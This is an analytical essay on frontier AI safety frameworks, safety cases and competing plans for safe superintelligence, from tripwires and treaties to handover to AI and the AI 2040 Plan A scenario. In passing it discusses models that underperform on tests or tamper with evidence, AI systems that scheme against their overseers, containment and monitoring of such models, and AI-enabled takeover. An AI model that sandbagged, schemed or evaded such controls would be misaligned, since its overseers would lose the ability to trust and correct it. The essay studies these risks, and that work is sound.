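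Defenders of tripwires can reply that a developer who must test for danger before each step already carries part of the burden. If a model fails at easy versions of a dangerous task despite serious efforts to help it, that is good evidence that it can't do the hard version. For weak models, then, the absence of danger signs nearly demonstrates safety. This argument becomes weaker as models approach the thresholds, where the two defaults begin to lead to different decisions.

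A safety case is the usual way to meet the full burden of proof. As described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Besides showing that it followed its own framework, the developer must justify the framework by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. The paper's sketch of such a case defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

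Engineers from other industries doubt that AI safety cases have lived up to this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that research on AI safety cases typically treats a system as safe because its developer can't find problems at deployment. They point out that in aerospace, the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of it. An AI equivalent might include changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or a decision not to use a design whose reasoning nobody can follow. If their criticism is right, some safety cases are presented as stage gates but work as tripwires, because the developer still argues that the system is safe on the grounds that no problems have been found.

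A good document may also hide how little its readers understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written paperwork are leading to safety cases without the understanding that used to go into them. They propose that whoever makes the decision should have to explain the case, predict how the system will behave, challenge the argument and revise it, and record what they don't understand. They have designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

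The most serious objection to requiring developers to show that their systems are safe is that nobody may be able to do it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internals of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there was no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. A strict rule could then amount to a ban of unknown length. People who think superintelligence would probably be disastrous consider that the right result, while those who expect large benefits from AI, or who doubt that everyone would obey the rule, think it would give up a lot for protection that might fail.

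Much of this dispute is about the standard of proof and who judges whether it has been met. A developer that writes and approves its own safety case before releasing a model has met the burden of proof only formally. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Following these recommendations would shift the burden in practice, but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing so unilaterally.

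### The MIRI authors' criticisms

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025) examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, but they speak for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding, but most of their criticisms don't depend on this view. All five companies have since revised or replaced the documents they reviewed, or had promised to.

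**Tests give a lower bound on a model's ability.** A test shows what a model did with the testers' prompts and tools. Users may later get more out of the same model with better tools or further training, and a capable model may underperform on purpose. Collman and colleagues therefore object when a company treats a low score as proof of low ability. When they quote the companies' frameworks, they insert the missing qualifications, such as adding "{we believe}" to Anthropic's claim that its basic protections are appropriate for all current models. Tests can also come too late. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, which assumes that no dangerous ability appears after a smaller increase.

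Developers mainly reply that they build in a safety margin, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. With Astra, a margin let OpenAI start tightening security more than three weeks before it confirmed what the model could do. Collman and colleagues answer that a model may have a dangerous ability without setting off the alert, or the company may see the alert and wrongly conclude that its safeguards are sufficient.

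Anthropic's record suggests that safety margins are rough. Its first policy called for tests with a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal. By February 2026, it found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could automate the work of junior AI researchers, and it was relying on more subjective judgments than it wanted.

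The newer frameworks have partly met this criticism. OpenAI now explicitly treats test results as a lower bound. Anthropic warns that models may learn to detect and manipulate tests, and recommends that analyses of highly capable models consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence. But these changes don't establish how often a test misses a dangerous model, a rate that the invented example assumed to be 20%. In 2025, none of the five frameworks had a process for estimating that rate.

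A gate can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, because each threshold is written for a known danger. Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where people must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't detect yet. They found that most frameworks attempted the first task, some made progress on the second, and almost none addressed the third. Meta considered only scenarios with a causal path that it could identify and simulate. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't understand the ability well enough, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

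They also argue that any one of several abilities could be enough to cause the same harm. A model might help create an engineered pathogen because it knows a lot of practical biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is good at planning and delegating. A test of biological knowledge could miss the other two abilities. And since abilities tend to improve together, a model that has crossed a threshold on the list may well have crossed one that isn't on it.

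Developers can revise their policies, and revisions have filled some of the gaps. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 listed three kinds of misuse and had an exploratory section on deceptive models. The current version also has thresholds for manipulation and misalignment. Anthropic previously described AI systems that subvert their operators' goals as a future risk. It now has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as training their successors, in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

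But revision depends on someone noticing the danger in time. The paper's analogy is a scorpion that can kill an explorer who has never heard of scorpions. A safeguard that doesn't rely on a list of known dangers is a better defence against surprises. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. This monitoring could catch a problem that no threshold describes, if the monitor recognises it as a problem. The criticism still applies to dangers that look harmless until the damage is done.

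Anthropic's earlier policy required a compelling case that no single threat outside its tests posed a substantial risk, but Collman and colleagues point out that this leaves open how much risk those threats pose together. If a hundred independent threats each had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rate at which tests miss dangerous abilities, and the most risk they would accept. Even a rough estimate of the chance of disaster from unanticipated threats would be useful, since a 20% chance calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

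A developer could object that such numbers would be guesses and would look more scientific than they are. The paper replies that it is better to state the guesses openly so that others can criticize them, because a company that continues to train models is already acting on some estimate. A company could also state its risk tolerance in words. Stelling and colleagues were willing to credit a clear statement of this kind, and the companies still scored badly.

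Anthropic has gone furthest toward meeting this criticism. Since February 2026 its policy has required Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models. The reports should assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify it, which is close to what the MIRI authors asked for. Anthropic also aims to have outsiders review them. Williams and Freund welcome the added transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. A risk estimate also constrains a company only if the company has said how much risk would be too much.

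### What a perfect gate would still lack

Suppose developers answered all of these criticisms, so that the gate covers every threat, the test never makes a mistake, and an independent body runs it. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the gate stops those 100 and lets the other 900 through. But if nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, all 1,000 candidates may be dangerous, in which case the gate stops them all. The gate has then worked perfectly, but there is still no safe superintelligence and no arrangement to stop someone elsewhere from building an unsafe one.

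A gate can help indirectly, because researchers can learn something from each rejection about what went wrong, and a company that can't sell its model has a strong reason to fix it. OpenAI used its halt in August 2026 to strengthen its security, but its engineers broadly knew what kind of improvements they needed. Making a superintelligence safe may require a scientific discovery, and a gate doesn't determine who will look for it, who will pay for the search, or what to do if it takes thirty years.

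Programmers face a version of this problem. In the notation Lamport teaches, an algorithm's text specifies which steps its processes may take, and the programmer must add a separate "fairness" requirement to make them take any. Roughly, fairness means a process must keep going whenever it can. Fairness doesn't help if every step is forbidden, so reaching the goal also depends on some step being permitted.

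## What a plan for safe superintelligence has to contain

*The Checklist* (2024) is Sam Bowman's account of what a company like Anthropic must accomplish for superhuman AI to turn out well. Bowman leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but the views are his own. His list has three chapters. In the first, the company prepares. In the second, its AI systems are roughly as able as human researchers and do much of the remaining safety work. In the third, its AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman lists no tasks for the company. He expected that by then governments would be heavily involved and the company would already have made its most important decisions.

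Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the proposal would be easier to judge if Bowman added "a clear exit plan" and explained why the resulting situation would be acceptable. People could then discuss separately whether that situation would be good and whether the earlier steps were likely to lead to it. He added that governments might use the plans people write now, since officials will have to ask somebody for help.

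### Six parts

Greenblatt's request covers the first two parts of a complete plan. The table lists all six, with a household in debt as a comparison.

| Part | Paying off credit cards | Making superintelligence safe |
|---|---|---|
| End state | No debts, and an income above the bills | Superintelligence exists safely, or nobody can build it |
| Argument that it is acceptable | The family can live on what is left | Why people could live with this situation, and why it would last |
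| Route | Clear the most expensive card first | Research, laws and agreements, in order |
| Assumptions | Both adults keep their jobs | For example, researchers can detect a deceptive model |
| Branches | If the car breaks down, pay the minimum for two months | What to do if researchers can't detect one |
| Other actors | The bank agrees to freeze the interest | Rival companies, governments, chip makers |

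Planners can easily leave out the argument for their end state, because that state seems obviously good to them. Greenblatt read *The Checklist* as a proposal to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its overseers intend, and then let the government take charge. He worried that a government in that position would by default build vastly superhuman AI as fast as possible. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI that can replace human researchers and AI that far surpasses them. So a plan has to say who will be in charge at the end and explain why they would be likely to act well.

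### An aligned superintelligence under legitimate control

Bowman's essay points to an end state in which superintelligence exists, does what it should and answers to legitimate institutions. By the end of his second chapter, developers must have either "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment or solved something almost as hard, such as corrigibility (a dependable willingness to let people correct the system or switch it off). The company should then help place the biggest decisions with institutions that have the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them, though Bowman notes that some of these may not exist yet.

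The technical part of showing that the world had reached this state would be very hard. *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why. A developer who relies on an AI's good motives gives it options that would let it seize control, and trusts it to reject them. Nobody can test whether it will reject them in the real situation without risking that it seizes control, and there is no second attempt if it does. The evidence would therefore have to be indirect. For example, researchers might understand a model's internals well enough to predict its behavior in new situations, and have a long record of such predictions coming true for weaker models. In 2025, alignment researchers at Anthropic thought it unlikely that they would gain an adequate understanding in time, and even less likely that they would know they had succeeded.

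A plan needs separate evidence that control of the system is legitimate. One sign would be that people outside the project can find out what instructions the system receives and replace whoever gives them. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would fail this test if its owner were accountable to nobody.

### A handover to trusted AI systems

Greenblatt prefers a plan that requires less of researchers. Developers would build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, establish that these systems are trustworthy, and leave the rest of the safety problem to them. He set out the details in February 2026 in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* After the handover, AI systems would do almost all the work of developing their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-term questions of value, such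 as how to govern the Earth.

He wants to hand over to AI systems with the lowest workable level of ability, because smarter systems are probably harder to align and check. Systems no smarter than top experts would still make very fast progress, since they might run more than thirty times as fast as a person.

These first systems wouldn't need to be perfect. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough, each generation will make the next more so. Redwood Research calls the set of good-enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it exists but thinks it may be very hard to get into. Given a good start, he tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that the AI systems would manage the remaining risks, even with a lead of only about a month.

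That figure leaves out much of the difficulty. The essay mostly assumes that the AI systems aren't scheming (secretly working against their overseers) and that nothing else makes tests of their behaviour badly misleading. Greenblatt himself says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the problem.

To show that a handover was safe, developers would need evidence that the AI systems work honestly and competently on tasks whose results people can't easily check, such as foreseeing a new kind of safety problem. They could build up a record by handing over some tasks while people still do others. But a system might do every smaller job faithfully and defect only once people trust it to create its successor. One participant in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* thinks such an intention to defect might be detectable, though this hasn't been demonstrated. *Preparing for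 the Intelligence Explosion* raises the separate objection that people can't always leave the challenges of very fast progress to future AI systems, so they need to start preparing for some of them now.

A handover to AI systems may also not be an end state, since human managers can stop planning at that point but the emergency continues under the new managers. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of strategy notes for a leading AI company, lists four ways the AI systems might end it. They could give rivals an alignment method with low enough overhead for them to use, develop AI faster than the rivals, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. The last option might include the company taking over the world. Many people who would welcome the first option would be horrified by the last, so an argument for a handover has to cover what the AI systems may do with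 their authority.

### A lasting ban until the science is ready

Several researchers at MIRI want governments to stop the race before anyone builds superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt on frontier development until researchers have justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think the halt could last decades. In their table of advantages and drawbacks, they call a halt "not a complete strategy".

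To show that this state had been reached, governments would need more than a signed treaty. They would need to know where nearly all advanced AI chips were and what their owners were doing with them. They would also need good reason to think they would catch a secret project before it finished. Since a halt might have to last for decades, it would have to survive changes of government in the countries that matter most.

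The ban is the end state if the science never becomes ready. Otherwise, it is a stage on the way to an aligned superintelligence, and the plan has to explain that transition too. *Keep The Future Human* defends a more settled variant in which companies keep building powerful AI tools under guaranteed human control, but nobody builds superintelligence. Developers could combine several components, none close to human-level generality, into a capable system that people can monitor and understand.

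Barnett and Scher also ask what success would look like under three alternatives to a halt. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. They see high risks of war, a bad permanent regime and losing control of the AI. In the second, private companies continue under light regulation. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how this could stay stable. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects, which works only while those projects remain visible and vulnerable. They give a halt the lowest overall risk, but it is their own proposal, and someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate all four options differently.

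### Three documents, part by part

*The Checklist* sets out a path for a company. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the nonprofit ControlAI, is a programme for governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty.

| Part | *The Checklist* | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft agreement |
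|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Barely described | Transformative AI under human control | No superintelligence until it can be safe |
| Argument that it is acceptable | Missing | People stay in charge of what they create | The costs are better than a risk of extinction |
| Route | Detailed up to human-level AI | Three phases | Detailed rules and a gradual start |
| Main assumption | AI can help to align its successors | Regulators everywhere can enforce the rules | Advanced AI still needs many specialised chips |
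| Branches | Preparations for a pause | Few in its summary | Escalating measures against violators |
| Other actors | Outside judges of safety, governments | Governments worldwide | The United States and China first |

Bowman's list is strongest on preparation. A company should stay close to the frontier, build safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to cause harm, and get its finances ready for a pause of unknown length. The most urgent item is to have several outside organisations, trusted across the political spectrum, that can judge whether a system is safe. Bowman acknowledges that Anthropic can't do much to create them, because they must be independent of the companies they judge.

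The list is weakest in its second chapter, when someone has to find a way to align systems much smarter than people. Bowman expects automated researchers to do most of that work. Greenblatt objected that the essay named no concrete research directions, and thought the few plausible ones would probably fail. Such a failure can undo all the preparation in the first chapter, because nothing in the third is meant to repair the damage. The two also disagreed about when to require protection against the most determined state attackers. Greenblatt wanted it once AI made capabilities research more than five times as productive, and Bowman only at a later stage.

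ControlAI's plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions intended to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, an international system keeps those limits from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. In the third, researchers build a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and use it to engineer AI that stays under human control. Some steps contain gates. For example, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, national regulators would license developers and allow a system to be released only if it had a valid safety case.

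ControlAI's proposal relies on these regulators having "adequate independence from political decision-making". The critique challenges that assumption with examples from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy that show how enforcement can fail. In its summary, ControlAI promises the results of the first two phases "with correct execution", but a plan that depends on dozens of governments needs a fallback for when one of them executes badly.

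Other readers questioned a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. ControlAI had tried to make the rule less restrictive by applying it only to AI found through mathematical optimisation, but one reader pointed out that this covers nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The science needed for the third phase would also have been useful in the first. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's director discusses why nobody can yet predict precisely what a future AI will be able to do. A regulator needs such predictions to set limits that hold for 20 years.

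### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

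A US pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every other country by offering security guarantees and access to computing power, and by threatening sanctions.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the lower limit could match what a run at the upper limit achieves now, since 3⁴·² is about 100. A single discovery can also be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's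 language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. If such research continued, home computers could eventually become dangerous. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and don't think anyone should.

They think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Countries would check on one another through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If they caught a violator, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the violator's project.

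*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the treaty, argues that countries have a reason to comply because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over opponents. This is a strong reason for leaders who believe it, but a leader who expects to align the system would expect to gain enormously from building it. The treaty therefore depends on persuading leaders that they can't yet align a superintelligence.

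Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, so they propose starting with smaller confidence-building measures. They also admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

The treaty proposal is vaguest about how the ban would end. The conditions might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under worldwide monitoring. The researchers leave the details open, so their treaty, like most of the companies' policies, lacks a precise restart condition. The researchers also foresee that if the agreement starts to fail, leaders may have to choose between the risk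 of a rival's secret project and the risk of building superintelligence themselves, but don't say how leaders should decide.

### How plans fail

Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose the planners give each step a fallback that rescues half of its failures. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the whole plan with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, without any improvement to the original steps.

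These numbers are invented, and a critic can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success give only an 11% chance overall. Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when people estimate each step separately, because the steps of a real plan are not independent. For example, how hard alignment turns out to be would affect almost every other step.

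Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step has a 95% chance of success in the easy case and a 65% chance in the hard one. The average is still 80%, but the plan as a whole now succeeds 77% of the time in the easy case and 12% in the hard one, or 44% overall, up from 33%. But the fallbacks may help much less than before. If they rescue half the failures when alignment is easy and none when it is hard, they raise the overall chance only from 44% to 50%.

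A good fallback should rely on different assumptions from the step it replaces. If a plan relies on AI to solve alignment, adding more AI systems to the research won't help much if those systems turn out to be untrustworthy. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that early systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it are more dangerous to build while it remains unsolved. An agreement to stop depends on politics instead, so it could still work if alignment proved very hard.

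The steps in a plan also draw on the same limited time. The strategy notes summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* are for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company pauses when its AI first becomes capable enough for a handover, and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. It must keep some of the lead in reserve, because the AI will also need time after the handover. A longer pause makes the handover safer but leaves less time afterwards, which makes that later period more dangerous.

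The plan in the notes has many branches. The company should pause earlier if it can't control its models well enough to reach the handover level, or if its lead is large enough to allow it. If alignment looks too hard, the company could let rivals overtake it and offer them its safety research. It could instead try to create digital copies of human minds that work at AI speed, though the notes call this almost hopeless in the time available. Contingency planning can't fully make up for starting with so little time, and the notes say that even with all these branches, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

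### Can anyone write such a plan yet?

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, doubts that a plan of this kind makes sense. When a commenter on one of his posts about the company's approach asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence, Shah answered that his plan, if he had one, might be to forecast capabilities and risks some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* quotes him as saying that he usually looks between three months and five years ahead. He said the goal isn't "Know how to align ASI [artificial superintelligence], or else do nothing".

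Shah has good reasons for working this way. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a developer has to produce a single model that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with other constraints. Detailed instructions for a system that doesn't exist would probably be wrong, and might draw effort away from problems that researchers can study today. Shah accepts that safety methods developed on AI systems that can't take over will at some point have to work on systems that can. But he expects that gap to be much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, and superintelligence, because researchers will have almost equally capable systems to learn from just before that point. He also sees no particularly compelling argument that AI will by default end up with goals catastrophically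 different from ours. He stressed that his opinions were his alone.

The commenter replied that large, important projects normally have a roadmap, and offered ten-to-one odds that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had one early on, even if the details later changed. A more detailed roadmap is easier to check for contradictions. If DeepMind had no plan for superintelligence, its leaders should know this, because they could then say so publicly, which might reduce the pressure to race.

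Shah's answer shows that they disagreed partly about what counts as a plan. If a plan is a list of core problems with plausible solutions to try, he said, DeepMind already had one in a paper of more than a hundred pages. That paper proposes two lines of defence. Developers train the model to be aligned, partly by giving human overseers AI help to judge its work, and they limit the damage from a misaligned model through monitoring and restricted access. These defences cover much of a route to safe superintelligence, but they don't specify the end state it should lead to.

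The more substantial disagreement is about whether developers will have enough time. Shah's approach works only if they can learn from one round before the next begins. DeepMind's paper considers it plausible that AI will automate research and set off a runaway acceleration, which would leave people very little time to notice problems and react. The paper responds that AI may take on more of the safety work, but this brings back the difficulties of a handover.

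A sudden jump in ability would be even worse for this approach, because it would leave no intermediate system to learn from. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a plan for such a jump can't be as detailed as one for gradual progress, but insists there "can't be no plan at all". Staff need to know beforehand who may raise the alarm and what happens afterwards, because there will be strong pressure not to raise it.

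Shah argues persuasively against fixing the technical steps years in advance, but the argument is weaker against choosing an end state or deciding who has the power to stop work, because these choices depend much less on how future models are built.

Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that gates could provide much of a plan. In his success story in *RSPs are pauses done right*, companies first promise to stop scaling at certain capability levels until they meet safety targets. Tests of what models can do are enough at first, because weak models couldn't take over even if they tried. The companies admit that they don't know what evidence would show that a stronger model was safe. Governments then turn the promises into law. By the time models could take over, researchers have learned to test whether they understand a model well enough to rule out deception, and the law requires developers to pass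 that test. A company that can't pass has to stop scaling and put its resources into understanding its models.

This addresses the limits of gates better than it may seem to, because a law that blocks every leading company until someone makes the missing discovery would direct a lot of money toward the search. Hubinger also thought that, unlike a vague call to stop, a pause with a clear condition for resuming was something governments could enact.

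One critic worried that, under pressure for results, people might fill the gap in the middle of the story with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself", and stop looking for what they had missed. Hubinger replied that he had marked the gap clearly, and that any success story told at the time had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. That is a fair defence of telling such stories, but the critic's worry still applies to the people who later have to write the test, because a law that demands proof of understanding could accept a weak substitute.

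In early 2025, another commenter thought the post's story had become less likely. Even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the next danger level, about a year and a half after its first policy, and durable regulation of American companies seemed unlikely to come in time. Hubinger pointed out that his story had included government action from the start. But that means the gates could work as he described only if governments acted, and the story included no plan for what to do if they didn't.

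## AI 2040: Plan A, a detailed plan and its weak points

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It runs from an agreement between the US and Chinese governments in 2029 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2040. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race between companies led to either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A describes what the group thinks should happen instead.

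The group recommends Plan A but puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summer 2026 interview with the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo. American leaders in the scenario make good decisions because the writers wanted to show what good decisions would achieve. Other countries behave as the writers think they really would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The group chose to write a scenario because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed.

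### An agreement for countries that may cheat

The AI Futures Project explained at the launch that superintelligence in this scenario would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. The group doesn't expect any company to gain much of a lead or to slow down alone. Even if a company aligned its AI, one person or a handful of people might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months.

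Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario, but he speaks for himself in *Introducing Plan A*, his post on Astral Codex Ten. In his account, several alarming advances convince the US government that it can't control AI while racing China. The president proposes joint rules, and China accepts because its leaders have similar fears and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie.

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement relies on controlling chips, which are hard to hide:

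- Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. They may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors to make sure of it.
- Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments trace the rest through sales records. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of all chips.
- Owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can see what the chips are doing.

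The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. The 80,000 Hours summary puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. The plan doesn't need a world regulator, because each government regulates its own companies and the others verify the results. Other countries join later in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

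A country could still use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

The penalty for breaking the agreement is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan puts nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, and their chips stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres are in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one country cheats, the other stops sending messages and destroys the data centres. Because the data centres are in third countries, the group hopes that nobody would die and no world war would follow. Each country also keeps a reserve equal to the computing power it had before the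 deal, so if the deal collapses, everyone should return to roughly where they started.

### Public research and a rising ceiling

Under Plan A, companies must publish how they train their models, including model designs and alignment methods, though customer conversations stay private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous practices or biases that a company has hidden in a model. Publication also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which makes a monopoly less likely.

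Plan A could also spread knowledge that makes powerful AI cheap to build. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader expected researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted secrecy rules like those for radar and nuclear weapons. Defenders of the plan replied that it already slows work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could secretly run it, and the deal would then depend on both being too afraid to try.

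Under the plan, companies may study new algorithms but can't use any that the member countries judge too dangerous, so most progress comes from more computing power. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in the monitored data centres, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together.

The governments also limit economic growth, because a small difference in growth rates could upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150% a year while China grows by 100%. If their economies started out equal, the American one would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰). The plan caps growth at one doubling a year and keeps AI-driven industry inside special zones that every member can inspect.

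### The pause and what reopens development

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. The safety case for these models rests mainly on control, which means keeping them where they could do little harm even if they tried, so developers don't have to prove that the models have good motives. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report suspicious behaviour to people. Staff also build deliberately misaligned models, under tight restrictions, to test whether such models could escape.

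During the pause, these expert-level models do alignment research. People first use them to produce AI that does such research honestly, then let billions of copies work on the rest of the problem. In the best case, this work replaces today's AI with a design whose safety can be proved mathematically. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years. A few months would be far too short, partly because a misaligned AI might conceal its aims until it no longer had to.

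The plan's final stage begins around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned. People then give the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for somebody attempting a coup. Next, the AIs decide when it is safe to build superintelligence. In the scenario they start almost at once, which Alexander says is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs wanted to wait until 2100, people should let them.

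Several of these steps are gates:

| Gate | What it holds back | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licensing | Delivery of new AI chips | The buyer has a licensed, monitored data centre |
| Review of algorithms | Use of a newly published method | The member countries don't judge it too dangerous |
| Capability ceiling | Models above the current limit | Both governments agree to raise the limit |
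| Handover | AI control of nuclear weapons | Near-certainty that the AI systems are aligned |
| End of the pause | Superintelligence | An alignment method that works for superintelligence |

Plan A pauses AI development at a level chosen for its usefulness, where AI should be capable enough to do most of the alignment research but still weak enough to contain, whereas a developer's policy stops work when tests suggest danger. Because the pause has a defined purpose, people can also check its progress. If the models still weren't producing honest alignment research after three years, governments could change the approach. A company waiting for unspecified "adequate safeguards" has no such test.

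Once a pause has a purpose, we can also ask how long it should last. Alexander lists four dangers that grow during a pause. The agreement may collapse, as the New START nuclear arms treaty did after the war in Ukraine began. A secret project may catch up. Better chips and algorithms may let a university laboratory build dangerous AI. The world also remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that aligned AI might prevent. Alexander concludes that the pause should last decades at most.

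Kokotajlo says the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but officials who expect the agreement to collapse soon would have a strong reason to accept weaker evidence and open the gate.

### Forethought's dry tinder

Forethought, a research organisation, makes the most detailed objection. Plan A holds back algorithmic progress when the world is on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but lets the stock of chips keep growing. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates while building huge wooden structures inside the city. If the agreement then failed, the intelligence explosion would be much faster than if it had happened at the start.

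The size of the effect follows from the AI Futures Project's own numbers. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or 2.1 in total, which Forethought rounds to a factor of 100. Growth then slows, but computing power still increases by another factor of about 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

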